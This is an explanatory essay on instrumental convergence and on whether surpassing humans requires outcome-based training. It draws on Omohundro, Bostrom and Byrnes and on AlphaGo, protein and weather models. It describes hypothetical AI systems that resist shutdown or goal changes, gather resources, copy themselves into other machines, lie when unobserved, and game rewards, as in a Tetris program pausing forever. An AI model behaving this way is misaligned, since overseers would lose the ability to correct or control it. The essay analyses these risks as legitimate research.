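# Does superhuman AI require training on outcomes, and would that bring back instrumental drives?

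## Two ways to train a capable system, and where drives were thought to come from

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share instrumental drives, which are tendencies to seek things useful for almost any goal, such as resources, influence or continued operation. Since about 2008 it has been one of the main reasons for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous, because it implies that even a system with a harmless goal could be dangerous. The thesis is older than today's language models, which gained much of their ability by learning to predict text that people had written. Many researchers now trace instrumental drives to outcome-based training, which strengthens whatever behavior led to a good result. On that view, a very intelligent system need not have such drives. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone can build a superhuman system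 without training it on outcomes.

### The classical claim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which described tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless their builders explicitly counteracted them. His example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so allowing that would be a very bad move by its own scoring. It would also play less chess if someone rewrote its goal, which gives it a reason to protect the goal. It has reason to improve its algorithms and get more energy and hardware too, because these would help it play more or better chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, Omohundro predicted that such a robot would break into other machines to copy itself. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears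 death or is malicious. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each drive to the conditional that if your goal is to play good chess, and doing a certain thing means more or better chess, then you should do that thing. The same reasoning applies to almost any simple goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the claim more general and more guarded. He argued that certain instrumental values raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. Another is keeping the same goal, which Bostrom thought more basic for software, since a program that can copy itself has little need to preserve any one copy. A third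 is acquiring resources, which help with nearly every goal. Even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to recount them, if it had no better use for those resources.

Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee better goals, but it makes an agent more likely to notice which means would serve the goals it has. He allowed for exceptions, since gathering resources may not be worth the effort and rivals of similar power complicate the calculation. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return serves most people's goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

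Both arguments start from a system that already pursues a goal. In his talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whatever its internal design. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, then asked what an agent with a final goal would do with that skill. They therefore concluded that instrumental drives follow in a wide range of cases if a system has a goal about the future, enough foresight to see what would serve it, and enough freedom to act. Neither argument settles how a machine would come to have such a goal. That gap looked small at the time. Through the 2010s, many people who hoped to build general AI expected to use reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a reward and the system learns to collect it.

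In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether building a tool that answers questions and wants nothing would avoid the problem. According to the reconstruction of his answer in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. A program that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest score will find plans that gather resources, whether or not anything in the program resembles a desire. The useful question about any training method is then whether it produces consequentialist search, which means choosing actions because of the future they are expected to bring about.

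Bostrom's 2012 paper also listed inheritance as a separate way to predict what a superintelligence would want. A mind made from a human template might keep the template's motives, though enhancement could corrupt them. He had emulated brains in mind. A model trained to imitate human writing is a much looser copy, but inheritance still describes it better than the chess robot does.

### Two training signals

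A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers written $\theta$. Training changes the parameters in many small steps to increase or decrease some quantity, and different kinds of training use different quantities.

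In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, that quantity is the cross-entropy of the next token:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens drawn from the corpus $D$, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximize. The loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave it one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in the corpus. To generate text, we draw a token from the model's predictions, append it to the text and repeat. Imitation learning means training a model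 to predict what people do and then letting it act on the predictions. The people whose recorded behavior it learns from are called its demonstrators.

Outcome-based training starts from a task $q$ and lets the model write a whole attempt $y$. Something then assigns the attempt a reward $R(q,y)$, and training raises the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[R(q,y)\right]$$

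The reward may be a bare pass or fail, which has no slope for small steps to follow. The basic policy gradient gets round this by adjusting the probabilities of the attempts. Since the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the direction of steepest improvement is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\big(R(q,y) - b\big)\sum_{t} \nabla \log P_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\right]$$

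where $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward on that task. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

Like a policy gradient step, a pretraining step follows a sum of terms $\nabla \log P_\theta$, one for each token. But in pretraining the tokens come from the corpus rather than the model, and their terms all count equally instead of being multiplied by the result of the whole attempt.

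Suppose a textbook in the corpus proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing the numbers as $2m+1$ and $2n+1$ and their sum as $2(m+n+1)$. At each position in this passage, pretraining raises the probability of the token that the textbook has there, without checking whether the proof is right. If a misprint turned the last 1 into a 2, pretraining would strengthen the misprint just as much. If the model had put most of its probability on the opening of a different but equally valid proof, pretraining would treat that as an error.

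At this stage, the context for every prediction comes from the corpus, not from the model's own earlier predictions. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, bases much of its argument on the fact that the gradient treats the earlier tokens as fixed, so training never favors an early token for making later ones easier to predict. (Errors on later tokens do shape how the network processes earlier ones internally, so it can learn to look ahead.) The essay calls such a model blind to consequences. The model still learns that mathematicians begin proofs with steps that are useful later, and it reproduces those steps because they are in the text.

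If the model now attempts the proof 16 times and an automatic checker accepts 4 of the attempts, the average reward is 0.25. Every token in the 4 accepted proofs gets a weight of +0.75, and every token in the 12 rejected ones gets −0.25. Every step in an accepted proof therefore grows more likely, including pointless detours, and every step in a rejected proof grows less likely, even if eleven of its twelve lines are sound. The update doesn't depend on whether any mathematician would have written the proof that way. But an opening move now earns credit for what it made possible hundreds of tokens later. This gives the training signal a means-ends structure, because a step gains weight to the extent that it helped to bring about the final result. Little besides good mathematics helps in an exercise this closed, whereas a reward for a year's profits would leave room for many other means.

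### How a current model passes through both

Developers apply the two signals one after the other. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes how even a base model can serve as a crude assistant by continuing a transcript in which an assistant helps a user. The post also points out that predicting a story about two colleagues who want the same job requires tracking what each of them wants. Goals are thus present in a base model as part of what it has to predict.

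Many developers then add a stage called mid-training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text with extra mathematics and code, and is meant to teach habits such as checking and backtracking that later rewards can strengthen. Next comes supervised fine-tuning on selected pairs of instructions and good answers. Both stages still use the cross-entropy objective, so the model is still learning by imitation, but from more carefully chosen examples.

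Preference tuning comes next in the traditional order. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, and a person or a small model that predicts people's preferences scores them. This already rewards whole attempts, but only for whether the judge approves of the text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for models meant for reasoning or agent work and go straight to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

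That last stage usually rewards the model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For the open model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against tests, rewarding code only if it passed every test. A faulty derivation that happens to reach the right number gets the full reward. RLVR is now used on a wide range of tasks. Nvidia's model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) went through a single RLVR stage that covered mathematics, software engineering, office work, web search, command-line use, safety and chat, with 16 attempts per sample.

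If all 16 attempts fail, each one's score equals the average, so the update is zero. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

### From intelligence to training

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, focuses on which kind of training gives a model its abilities when it has gone through both. He offers admittedly made-up odds that a model answers a request for a difficult proof correctly: 1 in $10^{50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining supplies 47 out of about 49.5, or 95% of the improvement. That is slightly less than the 99% Byrnes claims for imitation, but still most of it. Someone who only wants correct proofs would give RLVR most of the credit, because it raises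 the success rate from 1% to 30%.

Byrnes infers that today's models mostly behave decently because people mostly do, at least in writing, and because decent behavior in text is seldom a setup for betrayal. He expects training that selects for success by any means to gradually weaken this tendency.

Others reached a similar position by reasoning from the training objectives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic holds in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that training on prediction alone should produce a predictor, not an agent, even in the limit, and that this has so far stayed true as models grew. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from pretraining alone at 5 to 10 percent, and he now puts it at 1 to 5 percent. His highest estimate in 2024, 20 to 25 percent, was for outcome-based training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a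 company, and this case still worries him most. Such tasks directly reward gaining resources and influence. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* lists three factors that should matter: how much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning, how long the tasks are, and how much general problem-solving they require.

The results of scaling are decent evidence for the first half of this view, that training on prediction can produce considerable capability without producing an agent with aims of its own. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because few people use a pure base model for anything ambitious, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether a finished assistant contains some agency beyond the character it plays. The second half, that rewarding results introduces instrumental drives, so far rests mostly on argument, and an early, small test gave it mixed support. *Questioning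 Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) found that instrumental behavior in the open model OLMo-3 rose early in this kind of training and then fell below its starting level.

Some writers never accepted that drives depend on how a system is trained. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* treats the connection in its title as close to a tautology. On this view, AI systems showed little sign of wanting things because they were still bad at long projects, and the ability and the wanting would arrive together. If that is right, the training method hardly matters, because any system that can carry a large project past unforeseen obstacles already behaves as though it wants the result.

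One could also accept that instrumental drives come from outcome-based training rather than from intelligence itself, but argue that the two would still go together in superhuman systems. On this view, imitation cannot surpass the people imitated, so every route to superhuman systems requires outcome-based training, which produces instrumental drives. Byrnes comes close to this argument when he writes that language models could reach superintelligence only with far more selection for competence and far less influence from human text.

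## The argument that surpassing humans requires outcome-based training

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes that argument in full, as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. ASI is artificial superintelligence. By a ruthless sociopath he means a system that will lie, cheat or steal whenever this serves its ends and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He grants the optimist that this is a strange thing to expect, and that current language models aren't like it. His reasons for expecting it anyway come down to six steps:

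1. Random action almost never produces an impressive feat, so a system that achieves one must have some way of finding the right actions.
2. Only two ways work in practice, which are imitating skilled humans and consequentialist search.
3. Imitation cannot take a system far beyond the people it imitates.
4. A system far beyond humans must therefore rely on consequentialist search, which outcome-based training instills.
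5. Consequentialist search brings instrumental drives by default, that is, unless someone invents a way to prevent them.
6. Someone will build such a system, because it would be worth so much.

Byrnes is thinking of feats like founding an innovative company and running it for years, or inventing a new scientific paradigm, without human help.

Byrnes attributes nearly all the abilities of today's language models to imitation, which *Foom & Doom 2* describes as an odd mechanism. If you see Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream, you learn that the queue leads to ice cream, but you have no reason to join it unless you also want ice cream or want to fit in with Ahmed. In pretraining, the model learns to copy what people write without any such desire, whether or not copying serves a purpose, and it picks up their mostly decent behavior as well.

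Consequentialist search has no such anchor. Byrnes calls the algorithms that perform it "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a mild objective into an extreme one. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to maximize the probability that the human is happy, which might mean drugging the human by force. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". His evidence comes from reinforcement learning before language models took over the field, such as a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. This ruthlessness leads to instrumental drives once a system has enough freedom, though the two aren't quite the same. *Foom & Doom 2* points out that an AI could probably do almost any task better if it first sent out a copy of itself to gather resources and power.

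Humans are a possible counterexample to the fifth step, since they plan ahead and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent into a reward function. He therefore claims only that such AI would be ruthless by default. He thinks a solution probably exists and is looking for one.

### Either overtaken or changed

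Byrnes says it hardly matters for safety whether language models or some other kind of AI becomes superintelligent. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, he argues, they will never get far past the human data, and another kind of AI will eventually overtake them. Alternatively, someone may find a way to push language models far past the data. He thinks the only way to do this is to make them draw on the full power of consequentialist search, and that they would then lose what made them mild. He expects the first outcome, and his own research is about AI that would learn by reinforcement roughly as brains do.

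Both halves of the argument depend on the claim that imitation can take AI only so far. The optimist objects that individual people rarely go far beyond what they were taught either. Byrnes answers that humanity as a whole has done so, with the same brain design it had in the Pleistocene and no examples of science or industry to copy. He argues that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to do the same in a field that nobody has invented yet. The last step, that someone will build the more powerful system, rests on what he calls a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can do what humanity has done.

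One reader asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and the models stayed benign. He answered that it would depend on whether rewards had diluted the effect of pretraining to the point of irrelevance, not on their share of computing power. He said he would definitely feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from random parameters using only rewards for verifiable answers, and got a benign system. He would probably feel confused by a benign model whose written reasoning had stopped resembling any language. And he might feel confused if models trained on rewards began to produce results that their base models had practically no chance of producing, something like 1 in $10^{100}$, even with the cleverest sampling. A frontier model that still behaves decently after a great deal of reinforcement learning doesn't count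 against his view, because its decency may be left over from pretraining. That makes the second half of the either/or hard to refute with any system that begins as a language model.

### Where do you get your capabilities from?

Byrnes took the question behind his first two steps from *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled. The post starts from the idea that many subtasks are useful again and again, and that some process has to put solutions to them into an AI. It lists several such processes. Programmers can write the solutions by hand, though there are too many for this to be practical. A system can imitate people. It can learn to predict recordings of the world, such as video, which teaches it how things behave but gives it no skilled agent to copy. Human raters can judge its proposals, which tailcalled compares to programming because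 the raters think about what would happen instead of trying it. A system can also consider what its options would lead to and pick one that works.

After listing these sources of ability, tailcalled argues that they all depend on consequentialism. Each known source either is a form of consequentialism or, like imitation, borrows ability from elsewhere, and people had to find out what works before anyone could copy them. Because a single model can learn from the best people in every field, tailcalled expects imitation to reach the human level "and a bit beyond that", but not to produce abilities that are truly new. The post also draws a hopeful conclusion, which Byrnes later built on, that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not hold for imitators, because what people do is only worth copying if it already serves human ends.

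### The same limit, without the drives

Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, accept something close to the first four steps and draw an optimistic conclusion. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they hold that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" on its own across many important subjects, because human data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered. They suggest that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one to the other by running experiments and revising their ideas. Silver and Sutton argue that without this kind of contact with the world, an agent becomes an echo chamber of existing knowledge. They also wrote in April 2025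 that progress from human data alone was already slowing. That is a separate claim about the supply of useful data, and it could be wrong even if imitation has the limit they describe.

They think rewards from human raters have the same limit. An expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the assistant can never learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from the environment, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured level of carbon dioxide. People can be part of that environment. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Many of these are open-world consequence rewards, which depend on what happens in the world after the system acts. Training on them is close to the kind that worries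 Hubinger most.

But Silver and Sutton don't claim that such agents would seek power or resist being switched off. They acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that thinking in less human ways may make them harder to interpret. They also count it as a benefit that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent rewarded for making paperclips began to alarm people, its reward could change before it had used up the Earth's resources. They and Byrnes really differ on this point. Such correction works only while the agent allows it, and Omohundro's chess robot had a reason not to let anyone rewrite its goal. Silver and Sutton say perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, but they don't discuss this reason for an agent to resist correction.

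### The precedent of Go

Advocates of learning from results usually cite the board game Go. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games (100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine, 2017), then improved by playing against itself. One version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) then described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and saw no human games.

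AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that looks at a position and gives two outputs, a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction $v$ of who will win. Before each move in training, a search procedure used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. This gave a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which were usually much better than the network's own. When the game ended, the winner gave a result $z$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Training then adjusted the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

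$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the network better at predicting winners, and the last only keeps the parameters small. The middle term is a cross-entropy, the same kind of quantity that pretraining lowers. So the network learned its moves by imitating its own search. The results of games influenced those moves through $v$, which the search used to estimate which positions were promising. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

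AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, but a less famous comparison is better evidence about imitation. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on human games, using the human's actual move as the target in place of $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. On professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It was also a much stronger player, overtaking the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training, even though it was worse at predicting human moves.

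A later, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. DeepMind rated the different versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Player | Human games in training | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, at the start | Yes | 4,858 |
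| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | Yes | 5,185 |
| Its network alone | No | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee can't be put down to dropping the human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. When Silver and colleagues tested the two main design changes separately from the training method, each was worth about 600 points, which together is most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master used the new design but started from human data, which evidently didn't stop it from becoming superhuman, since it beat top professionals 60–0. AlphaGo Zero did beat Master 89–11, but Master also kept some hand-designed features of the older programs.

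Go is therefore strong evidence that a system can far surpass people by learning from results, without human examples. It is much weaker evidence that imitation can't surpass people, because the human-trained network had learned from amateurs and DeepMind compared it with the self-play version, not with the players it had copied. Go is almost no evidence about instrumental drives. AlphaGo Zero searches ruthlessly for a win, but it can only place stones, pass or resign. Byrnes himself is happy to have ruthless systems play chess or design chips. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, and Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this type never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones.

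### Starting from human data and staying near it

Since AlphaGo's successors changed several things at once, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, ran a more controlled comparison on a smaller, 9×9 board. They trained one network on games by the top 100 human players and another from scratch by reinforcement learning. They also took the imitator and gave it reinforcement learning afterwards, with a penalty for straying from its original behavior, as developers often do with language models. In the notation used earlier, training then maximizes

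$$J(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_\theta \,\Vert\, P_{\text{imitator}}\right)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new move probabilities have moved from the imitator's and $\beta$ sets how much this costs.

The network trained from scratch won every game against the pure imitator. Against the imitator with further training, it won 92% of games when $\beta$ was 0.5 but only 66% when $\beta$ was 0.1, a weaker penalty for departing from human play. Han and colleagues accept that with no penalty and unlimited training, the two methods could reach the same best strategy. Having to stay near human play therefore held the imitator back more than starting from human data did. Han and colleagues doubt that developers can simply drop the penalty when training language models, because a model may then drift into gibberish that still earns a high reward.

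They also ran a smaller test on an actual language model with 1.5 billion parameters, asking it which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one. It got 89% of unseen questions right before any extra training and 93% after reinforcement learning. When they first trained it to imitate answers without reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, it got 80%. This suggests that such imitation can reduce accuracy. It can't show that pretraining does, because every version had been pretrained.

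Han and colleagues want reasoning that carries over to unfamiliar problems, which is a different aim from surpassing humans. They found that language models available around the start of 2025 did poorly on simple tasks in obscure programming languages, averaging 12% in one and 29% in another. They propose training a model by reward from the start, on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, and moving it to ordinary language later. They don't discuss instrumental drives, but their Go result looks like a small example of Byrnes's either/or, because the penalty that held the network back is the same kind that keeps a language model close to how people write. Since a Go network has no decent behavior to begin with, the experiment measures only the benefit of weakening that penalty and not any loss of decency that might come with it.

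### Are there only two explanations?

Several readers of Byrnes's essay asked why imitation and consequentialist search should be the only options. He conceded that ordinary programming can also achieve impressive things, but he doubts it could reach superintelligence. If some other approach plausibly could, he thinks many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a reasonable guess about the state of the field, but it means the second step depends on nobody having found another such approach yet.

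The readers suggested ways to surpass humans without outcome-based training. One was to let a capable model think for a long time and then train it on the best of what it wrote. Byrnes replied that some of the writing would contain mistakes, which training would reinforce and later rounds would build on, so the model would end up worse. The process needs a way to separate good new ideas from bad ones, and he believes this has to be a test against results. Another suggestion was software that calls on language models at many points. He thinks this would fail because the models would have to work from large amounts of new knowledge that they hadn't learned in training.

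Another reader suggested that the model could sort its new ideas by verifying them and comparing them with the values it already has. Byrnes generally holds that open-ended learning goes wrong without some ground truth, and that a ground truth amounts to an objective for the system to maximize. This seems right but incomplete, because objectives differ in whether influence over people helps achieve them. A mathematician who rereads a proof line by line is testing it against the rules of logic, and influence over other people won't make an invalid line valid. Influence can, however, help a system that is rewarded for a year's profits. Calling both cases consequentialism hides this difference, which is the one that matters most for instrumental drives.

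The same reader pointed out that people learn a great deal from observations that surprise them, which isn't imitation and doesn't look consequentialist enough to be dangerous. Byrnes answered that this learning changes beliefs about how things are, whereas his two explanations are about how a system chooses what to do. In a new field, with nobody to copy, a system that predicts better still has to choose what to do. He counts thinking as action too, since a thinker has to choose which idea to pursue.

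That is a good answer for a system that works alone, but giving it means conceding that prediction is another source of ability, as in tailcalled's list. A network trained on decades of weather records can forecast next week's weather without copying a forecaster or receiving a reward for anything that happens afterwards. If people then use the forecast to decide when to harvest, they are the ones doing the consequentialist search. Byrnes narrows the explanations to two partly by considering only feats that an AI performs autonomously.

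A bigger problem than any of these candidates is that the argument uses "consequentialism" in two senses. Tailcalled applies the word to evolution, markets and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train all these networks. In this wide sense, the two-way split covers nearly every case, since any ability must come either from trying things out or from someone who already has it. But pretraining then counts as consequentialist too, and it doesn't follow that a base model seeks resources. Byrnes defines the term more narrowly, as having what amount to desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfill them. Such a system would plausibly have instrumental drives. But training on outcomes can also produce a system that doesn't search in this way when it acts. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without its search procedure, still came within 100 rating points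 of the program that beat the European champion. A model could also learn to plan by imitating people who plan. The argument's second step is therefore true only in the wide sense, while its fifth step needs the narrow one.

So the split leaves out some possibilities, and the argument fails as stated. A weaker claim still holds, which is that a system going far beyond human knowledge on its own needs some way to test new ideas that doesn't come from human examples. The test could be a company's profits, a proof checker, or prediction error, and these give a system very different reasons to seek resources or influence.

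## What "superhuman" can mean

Byrnes claims that imitation cannot take a system far beyond the people it imitates, but a system can surpass people narrowly or broadly. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at long division, and nobody expects it to seek power. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence, quoted in a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, instead requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills.

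Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, which a reading group summarized in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* adds Bostrom's condition that the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals can't. Each form is initially best at different tasks, but Bostrom thought any of them could eventually lead to the others.

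These forms describe whole minds. A system can also surpass people in one respect and not in others, so a finer division is more useful for testing Byrnes's claim:

| Kind | A system has it if | Nearest of Bostrom's forms |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | it performs at expert level in more fields than any one person | Collective |
| Speed and number | it does work of human quality much faster, or in many copies at once | Speed or collective |
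| Reliability | it makes fewer slips than the best person on tasks that skilled people can do | None |
| Accuracy on natural data | it predicts new measurements better than the best experts and the best theory-based programs | Quality, within one domain |
| Discovery | it produces a concept or method that no demonstrator had, which it or others can build on | Quality |

### Where imitation has a ceiling

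In principle, nothing limits how many fields an imitator can learn. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what both virologists and tax lawyers write, and one network can hold the knowledge of both. A model that matched the best specialist in each of 50 fields would surpass every individual in breadth, even if it didn't surpass those specialists in their own fields.

Speed and number depend mostly on hardware and money, but speed and number aren't always interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online, where one person working at ten times normal speed would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner. Large numbers may also add less than expected. A participant in the reading group calculated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and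 2000, and blamed the way science is organized. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either problem could also hold back a million copies of a model.

Bostrom's speed form requires more than doing familiar tasks quickly. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, and a typical person can spend a month learning an unfamiliar subject. Byrnes doubts that an imitator could learn a field that nobody has invented yet. If he is wrong, fast imitation would also be enough for discovery, because a thousand years of ordinary research would include many discoveries. If he is right, an imitator could answer every existing exam question in seconds and still not be a speed superintelligence.

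Reliability matters most in long tasks. If slips are independent, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a slip only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, the figure rises to 99%. A perfect imitator that samples from its predictions would slip as often as its demonstrators, since it learns to reproduce their mistakes too. But different people slip in different places, so a system that picks the most probable continuation can avoid many of their mistakes, though not the ones most demonstrators share, because there the mistake is the most probable continuation.

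Byrnes's claim is most plausible for discovery, since there is no example of the new concept to copy. A proof counts as discovery if it needed a construction nobody had thought of, as some AI-generated proofs did in 2026, but not if it only used a known method. Even for discovery, the claim isn't true by definition, because a model might combine familiar ideas in a way that none of its demonstrators did. That is easier to imagine for a single result than for decades of work in which each new idea depends on the last.

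### Protein structures

A network can also learn to predict records that come from instruments rather than people. Training works much as it does in pretraining, with a penalty for bad predictions. The network's accuracy is limited by the amount of data, the errors in the measurements and how predictable the measured thing is, not by the skill of a human demonstrator.

Proteins are the best-known case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Anfinsen's 1973 work with establishing that, under suitable conditions, the amino acid sequence determines the shape. Laboratories can measure shapes with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this is slow. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned mainly from sequences whose shapes laboratories had already measured. Training adjusted the network to bring its predicted atom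 positions closer to the measured ones. The network also uses related sequences from other species, because amino acids that change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein.

Every two years, a contest called CASP tests such programs on structures that aren't yet public. One of its main scores, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that the median score of the best prediction for each single protein passed 90 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 entered, and barely changed between 2022 and 2024. They think most predictions now agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. For three structures in 2024, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements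 to the experimental structures. The best single entrant that year was an automatic server, although methods with human input had done better for much of the contest's history.

The failures mostly reflect a shortage of data. In 2024, predictions for RNA were almost all poor unless a related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that even protein predictions succeed mainly when the protein has at least a distant relative of known structure. At the 2026 contest in Rome, a Chinese team took several first places by running multiple prediction engines in parallel and selecting among their results, as Mao and Yang report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*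 (2026).

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that AlphaFold doesn't derive protein shapes from an explicit theory of folding. Biologists can therefore get an excellent prediction without gaining a new concept, so accuracy and discovery need separate rows in the table.

Someone who agrees with tailcalled could object that the ability still comes from a kind of search, because evolution had already selected proteins that fold well. That is a reasonable point about proteins, but it doesn't apply to the weather, which no similar process selected.

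### Weather

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens next. A machine-learned model replaces the equations with a network trained on past weather. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FGN. It represents the atmosphere by 84 numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds at different heights, at every point on a quarter-degree grid. Given two snapshots six hours apart, FGN generates the next one, adds it to the input and repeats, taking 60 steps to produce a 15-day forecast.

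Because the weather is uncertain, FGN can generate many different forecasts from the same starting point. In training it makes two forecasts of each quantity, $x^1$ and $x^2$, and compares them with the recorded value $y$:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x^1 - y| + |x^2 - y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|x^1 - x^2|$$

The first part penalizes distance from the recorded value. The second reduces the penalty when the forecasts differ, which discourages false confidence. If the recorded temperature was 20 °C, two forecasts of 22 °C have a loss of 2, while forecasts of 18 °C and 22 °C have a loss of 0. Over many days, the average loss is lowest when the forecasts vary as much as the weather does under the same conditions.

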